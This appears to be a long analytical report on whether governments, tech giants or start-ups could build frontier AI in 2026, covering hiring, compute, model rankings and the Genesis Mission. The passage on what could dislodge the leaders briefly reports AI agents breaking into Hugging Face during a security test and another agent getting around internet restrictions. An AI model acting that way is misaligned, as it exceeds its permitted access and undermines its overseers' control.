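Citizenship requirements rule out many candidates for government work. Most US civil service jobs are open only to citizens and nationals, and a top-secret clearance normally requires citizenship. Yet 55% of those who earned doctorates in AI-related software fields at American universities in 2024 were not US residents, according to Stanford HAI. The share was 67% for master's degrees. At most about 45% of these new PhDs, then, could apply for a typical federal post. The eligible share is probably higher among experienced engineers, some of whom have become citizens since they graduated. A national laboratory run by a contractor can employ foreigners on unclassified work, but a secret project could not.

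*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The country still has more of them than any other, so the decline affects future recruitment more than present strength. It hurts American companies as well as the government. Other countries benefit only if they can offer comparable work to the people who stay away.

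Government hiring is also slow. Federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a post in 2023, and a high-level clearance can add many months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained in January 2026 that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles took months and years. A company can make an offer within days of an interview, and a candidate who already has one is unlikely to wait for the government.

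Senior federal employees whose basic pay is at least $197,220 also face legal restrictions on some of their dealings with the government after they leave. That threshold is $20 above the General Schedule's pay ceiling, so the rule exempts most ordinary staff but covers the better-paid scientists a frontier project would want. Someone planning to spend two years in government and then return to a company that sells to it would have to consider these restrictions.

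Researchers also want enough compute to test their ideas. If 1,500 researchers (an invented number) shared OpenAI's roughly 900,000 H100e for research and training, each would have 600. A government laboratory with 10,000 H100e and 300 researchers would have 33 for each. A scientist who moved there would have to give up most large experiments, whatever the salary. A new laboratory therefore has to secure chips and staff at about the same time. Securing the chips first is expensive, because 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour cost $4.8 million a day even when idle.

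*The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that they favoured spending extra money on hiring people over buying compute. But CSET collected the answers before ChatGPT came out, and few of the researchers were training the largest models, so the survey is better evidence about university departments in 2022 than about frontier laboratories now.

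Finally, a government has to keep the people it has. The Pentagon had over 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits the government for Congress. MeriTalk reports that during that year the Pentagon approved about 53,200 voluntary resignations under a government-wide programme and, because of a hiring freeze, hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years. These figures cover every kind of job, and nobody has shown how many AI specialists left. But an engineer with a secure job elsewhere would have reason to wonder how long a federal job would last.

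### What governments have tried

The United States has ways around the normal government hiring rules. One law lets the Pentagon employ up to 2,500 "highly qualified experts" at a time for terms of up to five years, though their total pay is capped. The Biden administration hired more than 200 AI specialists across the government in a "talent surge" that began in late 2023, mostly to work on using and overseeing AI. Special hiring authority helps with that kind of work, but it doesn't give the government a team that can train frontier models.

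In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years each, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, to modernise federal systems and bring AI into agencies. Private companies agreed to take part, and their employees can join temporarily. Two years is long enough to rebuild a tax system's software but short for a frontier laboratory, where much of an engineer's value comes from what the team learned in previous training runs.

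In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who used to lead OpenAI's research. Because they serve part-time and could keep their civilian careers, the Army gets advice from people it could not afford to employ full-time. But it gets almost none of the daily engineering that a training run requires. It also has to watch for conflicts of interest, because some of these officers' companies want its business.

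Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has done best at hiring. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is less than the US federal maximum. So some experts will accept a large pay cut for public work if the job is interesting and gives them access to the leading models. But the institute tests models that companies have built, so its success doesn't show that the same people would join a government laboratory that had to build its own. Such a laboratory would also need far more staff and compute.

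The Pentagon's shortage of AI talent predates the recent cuts. In 2021 a national commission on AI called it one of the greatest obstacles to making the country "AI-ready" by 2025. GAO later examined whether the department had defined and identified its AI workforce, since the department can't know how many more people it needs without knowing whom it already has. GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for this work and set a timeline for finishing it. In October 2026 GAO was still asking Congress to order the department to act on this.

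The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps military teams use AI safely and lawfully, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects under way. Its working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April 2026.

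Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the department reorganised the division's parent office, and that they had put other work ahead of the council's meetings. GAO recommended that the department deal with the shortage, and the department agreed but had not done so by 22 October, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. These were oversight jobs that would not have involved training frontier models. The finding is better evidence that authorised posts can stay empty when leaders don't treat them as urgent than that the government can't attract AI experts. That is a reason to discount any plan that counts authorised posts as staff already hired.

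### Wartime laboratories and fast starters

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample. It recruited many of the world's best physicists, who came because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. It also got around the barriers that now look so hard to overcome. Enrico Fermi, who led the work on the first nuclear reactor in 1942, didn't become an American citizen until 1944. When some physicists refused to become army officers, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under a contract and employed them as civilians.

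An emergency like the one that prompted the Manhattan Project might persuade AI engineers to accept government pay, but other conditions have changed. In 1942 most physicists worked at universities, and no company was offering them 200 times a government salary to do the same research. The project was also the only serious programme in the country. An AI engineer who wants to serve the public can now work for a company that already has the chips and works for the military, and may reasonably think this is more effective. A government would have its best chance of hiring these engineers if it could offer comparable compute and a mission that the companies can't offer.

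The government can contract for people it can't hire, since federal pay ceilings don't apply to a contractor's staff. Its small workforce is therefore less of a handicap when it only wants to use a model, but it still needs enough experts of its own to choose a supplier and check the work.

xAI built a team quickly but found it harder to keep. It started in 2023 with twelve founders, several of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and released the record-sized Grok 3 less than two years later. Elon Musk could offer recruits shares, a vast computing cluster and a great deal of freedom, but about half of the founders had left by February 2026.

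DeepSeek is the more important case, because it relied much less on hiring from the leaders. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers behind its papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Evidently, a company can train strong engineers itself instead of bidding for a few hundred famous ones, if it picks talented graduates and lets them practise on real hardware. This weakens the claim that nobody can enter without the incumbents' staff.

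DeepSeek's example does not directly show that a government laboratory could compete. The hedge fund that backed DeepSeek had bought thousands of AI chips before founding it, and the company could hire and promote as it liked. Its models also followed the leaders by some months, which is easier than leading. A ministry that copied the approach would need the same freedom to hire and promote, as well as several years of patience, and could realistically expect only to follow the leaders.

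The best evidence about an entrant's people is the models they have trained. A team whose leaders have completed a large training run deserves much more confidence than one with many vacancies and a generous salary budget. How long the leaders are bound to stay also matters. Companies often spread pay over several years or tie it to the project's progress to keep people from leaving, as Chu describes. Some large firms license a start-up's technology mainly to hire its staff, and a new laboratory could lose its whole senior team in one such deal.

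### Using AI to replace scarce staff

Hiring and keeping people would matter less if AI could do the research, and the leading companies now claim that it does a substantial part. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May. In September it estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

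These are the companies' own measurements, and both companies have an interest in impressive results. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, and people supervised the work Claude led. The share of code is a weak measure of research progress, because a company can write far more code without learning much more from it. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, and people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security.

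In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and newer models may do better. Still, this fits what the companies describe. AI has taken over a lot of implementation, but people still decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results.

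This would reduce an entrant's need for ordinary engineers sooner than its need for the few people who lead training. If Anthropic's 26% meant a 26% saving in labour, a laboratory that used to need 400 researchers would still need about 300. The true saving could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Either way, the laboratory would still need leaders with experience of frontier training.

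The companies that hold the best models are also likely to benefit from them first. They can use a new model internally before releasing it, connect it to their own code and records of past experiments, and decide how much compute to give it. An outsider has to wait for access and pay for it, and providers commonly forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. A government might negotiate better terms, but it would then depend on a company it was trying to match.

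An entrant could avoid that dependence by using an open-weight model, but these models lag behind the leading ones by six to seven months in cyber abilities. If the same lag holds for research, an entrant using one in August 2026 would have had roughly the help that Anthropic had in February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work. The entrant would need chips to run its automated researchers as well as to train its model, so saving on staff would mean spending more on compute.

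## Judging large technology firms and independent AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest models in late 2026, but they are not the richest candidates. Google is close behind them and Meta is further back. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple make far larger profits than either leader, but none has a model of its own near the top. Money and chips are necessary, but ranking these companies by wealth alone would badly misplace several of them.

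### Who leads at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one of two indexes that are useful for comparing the companies. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so models released years apart can be compared. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress.

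On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Google had been to the top since February. Two newer models, apparently Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

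The other index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It is a weighted average of nine tests, in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the tests are in English and mostly use text. It rebuilt the index on 27 October and now keeps the questions or answers private for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows the position in mid-November.

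| Company | Best model measured | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 15 |

Fable's score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Google's comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's score of 62 is the 57 points of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor plus the five points Astra gained. Meta's score of 50 is based on Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which put Muse Wonder Full nine points behind Carbon when Carbon had 59.

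The order of the top three is unstable. First place changed hands twice between 27 October and 17 November, from Opus 5.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon and then to Fable 5.2. Fable leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The choice of tests matters even more. On 3 September, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On the rebuilt index, Claude Fable 5.1 was eight points behind. Jaeho Lee found a similar split by subject on Epoch AI's index, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on research firm SemiAnalysis's own test of valuable professional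 work, despite being weak at software engineering.

Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore best treated as level, and Google is close enough to overtake either of them with one release. The evidence that Meta trails is stronger, because a 15-point gap is much larger than a change of setting can explain. Even so, Meta's score of 50 is one point higher than that of Fable 5.1, which was Anthropic's newest top model in early September.

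### Rich firms that fell behind

Meta had money, chips and experienced researchers when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The models disappointed users, and the version Meta had entered in a popular public ranking turned out to be specially tuned and different from the one it released. Meta held back the largest model, Behemoth. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes reported discussions at Meta about dropping Behemoth for a closed model, less than a year after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models.

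Zuckerberg then rebuilt the organisation. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The enormous pay offers that summer were part of this effort. Epoch AI reports that Zuckerberg also promised the group "industry-leading levels of compute", and suggests that some of the chips had to come from Meta's advertising systems.

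The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after forming. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 roughly matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, though Fable 5.1 was three points ahead. In October, Muse Wonder Full led one of the main index's nine tests, which covers long professional documents. Meta had lacked leadership and organisation more than resources, and fixing that took over a year even though it already had the chips. An entrant that had to buy chips and build a team at the same time would probably need longer.

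Microsoft started building its own frontier models late because it had little reason to pay for them. It had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and could sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Its contract with OpenAI also limited its freedom to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most human work) until the companies revised it in October 2025. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024, but it did not release MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it trained entirely in-house under him, until August 2025. It trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, a small fraction of the cluster that xAI had used for Grok 3.

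Amazon had the largest cloud business and its own AI chips, but it released its Nova models only in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT. By then it had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, whose Claude models it sells through its cloud, so it could profit from AI whether or not Nova succeeded. In December 2025 it put its model, chip and quantum-computing teams under one executive, Peter DeSantis, which suggests that organisation had been part of the problem, though the low priority Amazon gave to building its own models was probably a larger part.

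Apple is the clearest case of a company that could afford to compete and chose not to. In its 2025 financial year it spent about $13 billion on capital expenditure and about $90 billion on buying back its own shares. It postponed a major upgrade of its Siri assistant in March 2025, lost the head of its model team to Meta that summer, and announced in January 2026 that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple didn't make frontier AI a priority, and it later lacked the people as well, because researchers who want to train frontier models have little reason to stay at a company that isn't buying the chips to do it.

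All three companies could use someone else's model, so building a second-rate one of their own looked like a poor investment. Holding back may have been a sensible business decision, but it has given them less practice at frontier training. They could still improve quickly. Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about the size of Microsoft's and Amazon's internal efforts, which may by now have a lot of compute.

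### How OpenAI and Anthropic get their compute

OpenAI was training large language models by 2018, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies had years of practice before most large firms treated the field as urgent. Neither company has to share its chips with a search engine or a social network, as Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory do.

Being early and focused doesn't pay for chips. The two companies get them by combining shares in themselves, long-term cloud contracts and revenue from customers. A deal that Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in November 2025 shows how the parts fit together:

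1. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips.
3. Microsoft would sell Claude to its own cloud customers, which gives Anthropic more revenue to pay the bill.

If both investors paid in full, their $15 billion would cover half of Anthropic's commitment. The rest would have to come from customers or other investors. Microsoft gets a stake and a large order, Nvidia gets a stake and chip sales, and Anthropic gets computing power before it has earned the money for it.

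OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft is similar but larger. After their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI has since signed new contracts with other suppliers, including Amazon.

These deals only last if customers arrive, and for Anthropic they have. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Cloud companies are much more willing to build data centres for a customer growing this quickly, and in April alone Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

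The obvious criticism of these deals is that an investor's cash comes back to it as cloud revenue. The deals still have value, because Anthropic gets real chips and sells real services with them. But they also tie the companies' finances together. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Microsoft could lose an investment and a customer at the same time.

Like Google, Amazon and Microsoft are both suppliers and rivals, because they have their own models. A supplier could favour its own laboratory when chips are scarce, or charge more when a contract ends. But it has good reasons not to, because it would lose revenue and damage a company it partly owns. Anthropic's best protection is its use of chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so losing one supplier would hurt badly but probably wouldn't stop it. A new entrant with a single cloud partner wouldn't have that protection.

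### Testing late entry

xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer can reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and it released its first model, Grok, that November. By the end of 2024 it had raised about $12 billion and had the first part of Colossus running. Grok 3 followed in February 2025. In July 2025 Grok 4 was only about a month behind the trend in the best scores on Epoch AI's index, although xAI has been almost a year behind at other times.

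xAI did less well at finding customers. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then started renting out chips that xAI could have used. The original rentals to Anthropic and Google covered about 40% of the computing power at Colossus, and Anthropic has since increased its share. The rentals are good business, but the chips now help improve two competing models. xAI is still competing, and its Grok 4.7 beat Gemini 4 Carbon at office work in November, according to Tom's Hardware. But xAI's experience shows that an entrant can build a strong model and still have more chips than its own business can use.

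Repeating xAI's entry would now cost much more. Its first 100,000 H100s equalled about a quarter of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, matching a quarter of it would take about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, as much as OpenAI's entire fleet a year earlier. Renting that much at the 2025 contract prices given above would cost $19 billion to $24 billion a year.

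Three newer companies have famous founders but much less money:

- **Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A company following that plan has no product for outsiders to test and no revenue to pay for chips. One of its three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.
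- **Thinking Machines Lab.** Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion within months. Several co-founders have since left, including two who returned to OpenAI in January 2026. In November 2026 the company released what PYMNTS describes as a lower-cost model, which puts it in the market for cheaper AI and not in the contest for first place.
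- **Reflection AI.** Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models in the United States. A year later, the top open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index were all Chinese, so it had not yet reached its goal.

Two billion dollars would have paid for about a month of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026. These companies may produce valuable research or products, but at that level of funding they can't lead by copying the leaders' approach and would have to get much more from each chip.

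Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. Such a company might invent better methods, but testing whether they work at large scale takes a lot of compute, and the leaders have good researchers too. It might also copy the leaders' discoveries. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But the leaders keep advancing while others copy them, and they can copy the smaller company's discoveries too.

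Distillation looked most promising. Weak evidence from Epoch AI suggests that it can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. But small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Leading companies can also keep their best models away from imitators. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and Anthropic makes organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

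A small laboratory can get closer to the frontier than one would expect from its budget, but it would probably need a new method or much more money to lead.

### What could dislodge the leaders

A funding shortfall is the most direct threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, because both need investors to help pay for the compute they have ordered. Google and Meta depend on outside investors much less. A shortfall could also help newcomers, because the chips would still exist and a cloud company that lost its biggest customer would need another one quickly. A well-funded entrant might then get cheap capacity in 2027 or 2028 that it can't find now.

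The leaders also stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused more training after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

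Google used that time well, announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and then briefly taking first place on Artificial Analysis' index with Carbon. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and the model immediately ranked second. The pauses may have kept OpenAI out of first place for a few weeks, but they didn't change which companies could compete for it.

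The trend on Epoch AI's index is 14 points a year, so a company that stopped improving for two weeks would fall about half a point behind, well within the index's margin of error. After six months it would be seven points behind, which would matter a lot. A leader can therefore pause briefly without falling far behind, especially when its main competitor is pausing too. A long pause by one company alone would put it much further behind, so each company has a reason to want the others to stop at the same time.

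Competition law makes a coordinated slowdown harder to arrange. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, but US antitrust law generally treats agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal. Companies would face less legal risk if the government required or authorised the slowdown.

Regulators could also challenge the cloud deals, though so far they have left them in place. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could lock AI companies in to their cloud suppliers and make it harder for start-ups to get chips and staff. Britain's competition authority looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. The US Justice Department at one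 point wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, which would not have changed who had the chips, but it dropped the demand in March 2025.

A change of method could do more to threaten the leaders. The last big change was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, and other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI was already a leader, as were the discoverers of scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute, and of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A new method would threaten the leaders most if it needed little compute and its inventors could keep it secret for a while.

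### Will the field narrow further?

Frontier AI development may become more concentrated because a better model brings in revenue, which pays for the compute to build the next one. AI that speeds up AI research could strengthen this effect. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, estimated in November that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If a follower with older models got a speed-up of 1.4 times (an invented figure), the leader would gain about half a year on it every year. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

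Open-weight models have also done worse on harder tests. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, hadn't yet been released, and the best one people could download trailed the leader by 26 points. The results suggest that easier tests had made open-weight models look closer to the leader than they were. Because the tests changed, the wider gap doesn't prove that open-weight developers had lost ground since the previous version.

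The first argument against concentration is that leads have become short. The longest lead on Epoch AI's index was GPT-4's, which began in 2023. Google has since come back from well behind, and Meta rebuilt its laboratory and was competitive at coding again within about fourteen months. In October, six models from five companies each led at least one of Artificial Analysis' nine tests. Customers also have cheap alternatives. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, so a leader that raised its prices could lose a lot of business.

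Concentration is more likely to come from a lack of new entrants than from current competitors dropping out. Google and Meta can fund themselves, and each has shown it can recover from a bad year, so a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI alone looks unlikely in the next two or three years. But the cost of entry has risen several-fold since xAI entered, and none of the start-ups that followed has come close to matching its compute. The next serious private competitor is more likely to be a company that already has the chips, such as Amazon or Microsoft, than a new start-up.

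## Judging whether a government could build its own frontier model

The United States has the best chance of any government, so if it would struggle to build a frontier model, most others would struggle more. It has the largest budget, most of the leading AI companies, and national laboratories with decades of experience running supercomputers. The US Department of Energy owns three of the four fastest machines on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

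### The national laboratories' computers

The TOP500 is a poor guide to AI compute because it measures 64-bit speed. By that measure, Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026, is about a sixth as fast as Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory. But Lux's 4,000 or so AMD chips can perform up to 20 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Dividing that by an H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives about 10,000 H100e. Frontier has nine times as many chips, but they don't run any faster with 8-bit numbers and come to only about 7,000 H100e.

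| Machine and laboratory | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Argonne | 63,700 Intel Max | At most 54,000 | Running |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | Running |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | Running |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 38,000 AMD MI250X | 7,000 | Running |
| TARA, Argonne | 2,688 Nvidia GH200 | 2,700 | Running |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,000 | Still being set up in May 2026 |
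| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin (planned) | 400,000–900,000 | Not running |

The five running machines total about 118,000 H100e, or 7% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even that overstates the compute available for building a frontier model, because El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and AMD, which paid part of the cost of Lux, gets about half of its hours. Argonne recently switched on TARA, according to DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*, but that machine is for running existing models and automating experiments.

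Solstice would be far larger than all of these together. The original plan was for 100,000 Blackwell chips, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. That would have been about 250,000 H100e. By May 2026 the department was planning to use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, gentic.news reports. Each can perform 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech, about four times an H100's speed in that format. At 8 bits, the basis for H100e, the ratio is closer to nine, so the higher figure in the table is the better one. Using that figure, Solstice would have about half as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2026, Solstice would have about an eighth as much as OpenAI's new total.

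Nvidia's headline figure for the original Solstice and Equinox was 2,200 exaflops, or 2,200 × 10^18 operations a second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warns that this is not comparable with the usual supercomputer ratings. It can't be converted directly to H100e either. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 1.1 million H100e, four times what 110,000 Blackwell chips amount to. Nvidia presumably counted 4-bit operations and assumed a shortcut that skips zeros.

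By the summer of 2026, nobody had settled who would pay for a machine of this size. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build a centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. The site, size and supplier all match Solstice, so this is probably the same project under another name. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the laboratory wanted at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months and hoped to largely avoid using taxpayers' money. Argonne made this request nine months after Solstice was announced, whereas xAI had built the first part of Colossus in four months.

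### What the Genesis Mission is for

Solstice and Lux belong to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that combines the government's scientific data, its supercomputers and AI models. The administration compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, but the official goal is for American scientists and engineers to become twice as productive within ten years, and for their work to have twice the impact, according to the US Department of Energy's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (2026). That goal doesn't require the government to have the best general-purpose model in the world.

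The mission's work mostly involves using AI, with some training of specialised models. One project on Lux combines design, robotics and maintenance planning for a fusion power plant. Another builds custom models for materials such as 3D-printed alloys, and a third forecasts river flow and temperature weeks to years ahead. Argonne runs a service that gives scientists open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside its own AuroraGPT, according to MeriTalk's *DOE's Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers*. That laboratories are building their research tools around these companies' models indicates that the mission is not meant to replace the companies.

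In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the US Department of Energy now describes its Genesis Mission as "Super Intelligence" for science. The phrase is a label for 297 research projects and does not mean the department is training a superintelligent system.

The leading companies joined as partners at the start. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia (US Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The memorandums record an intention to work together. Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a request for information.

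The mission's finances are easy to misread because officials quote several large figures that measure different things:

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner commitments, July 2026 | Over $800 million | Computing credits, model access, expertise and some cash |
| Partner commitments, November 2026 | $2.5 billion | The same kinds of help |
| Federal agencies' commitments | Over $5 billion | Spending by 15 to 20 agencies, partly in future years |
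| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | AI supercomputers at the Department of Energy |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | At most $467.8 million | Genesis work in three of the department's offices |

Microsoft, one of the partners, is contributing $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million is for engineering and support (Burt, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, 2026). Researchers can do useful work with that, but they can't use it to buy a cluster. The agencies' $5 billion is spread widely. It includes more than $1.3 billion that the Defense Department planned to commit in the 2027 fiscal year and over $400 million for test beds at the National Science Foundation (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026).

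Appropriations, the money Congress lets an agency spend, are much smaller. The $1.2 billion request would have paid for several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*, but both chambers rejected it. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, a stopgap law kept the department at its 2026 funding level until 11 December while Congress negotiated, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, said funding was limiting what the mission could do. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, it would have used up the Senate's $467.8 million in about eight days.

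More money for Genesis may also mean less for other public research. The White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion in 2027 (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Genesis may be a good science programme, but it gives little indication of what a government could do if it tried to build a frontier model. The best starting point for judging that is an estimate of a much larger project that nobody has begun.

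### Checking Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

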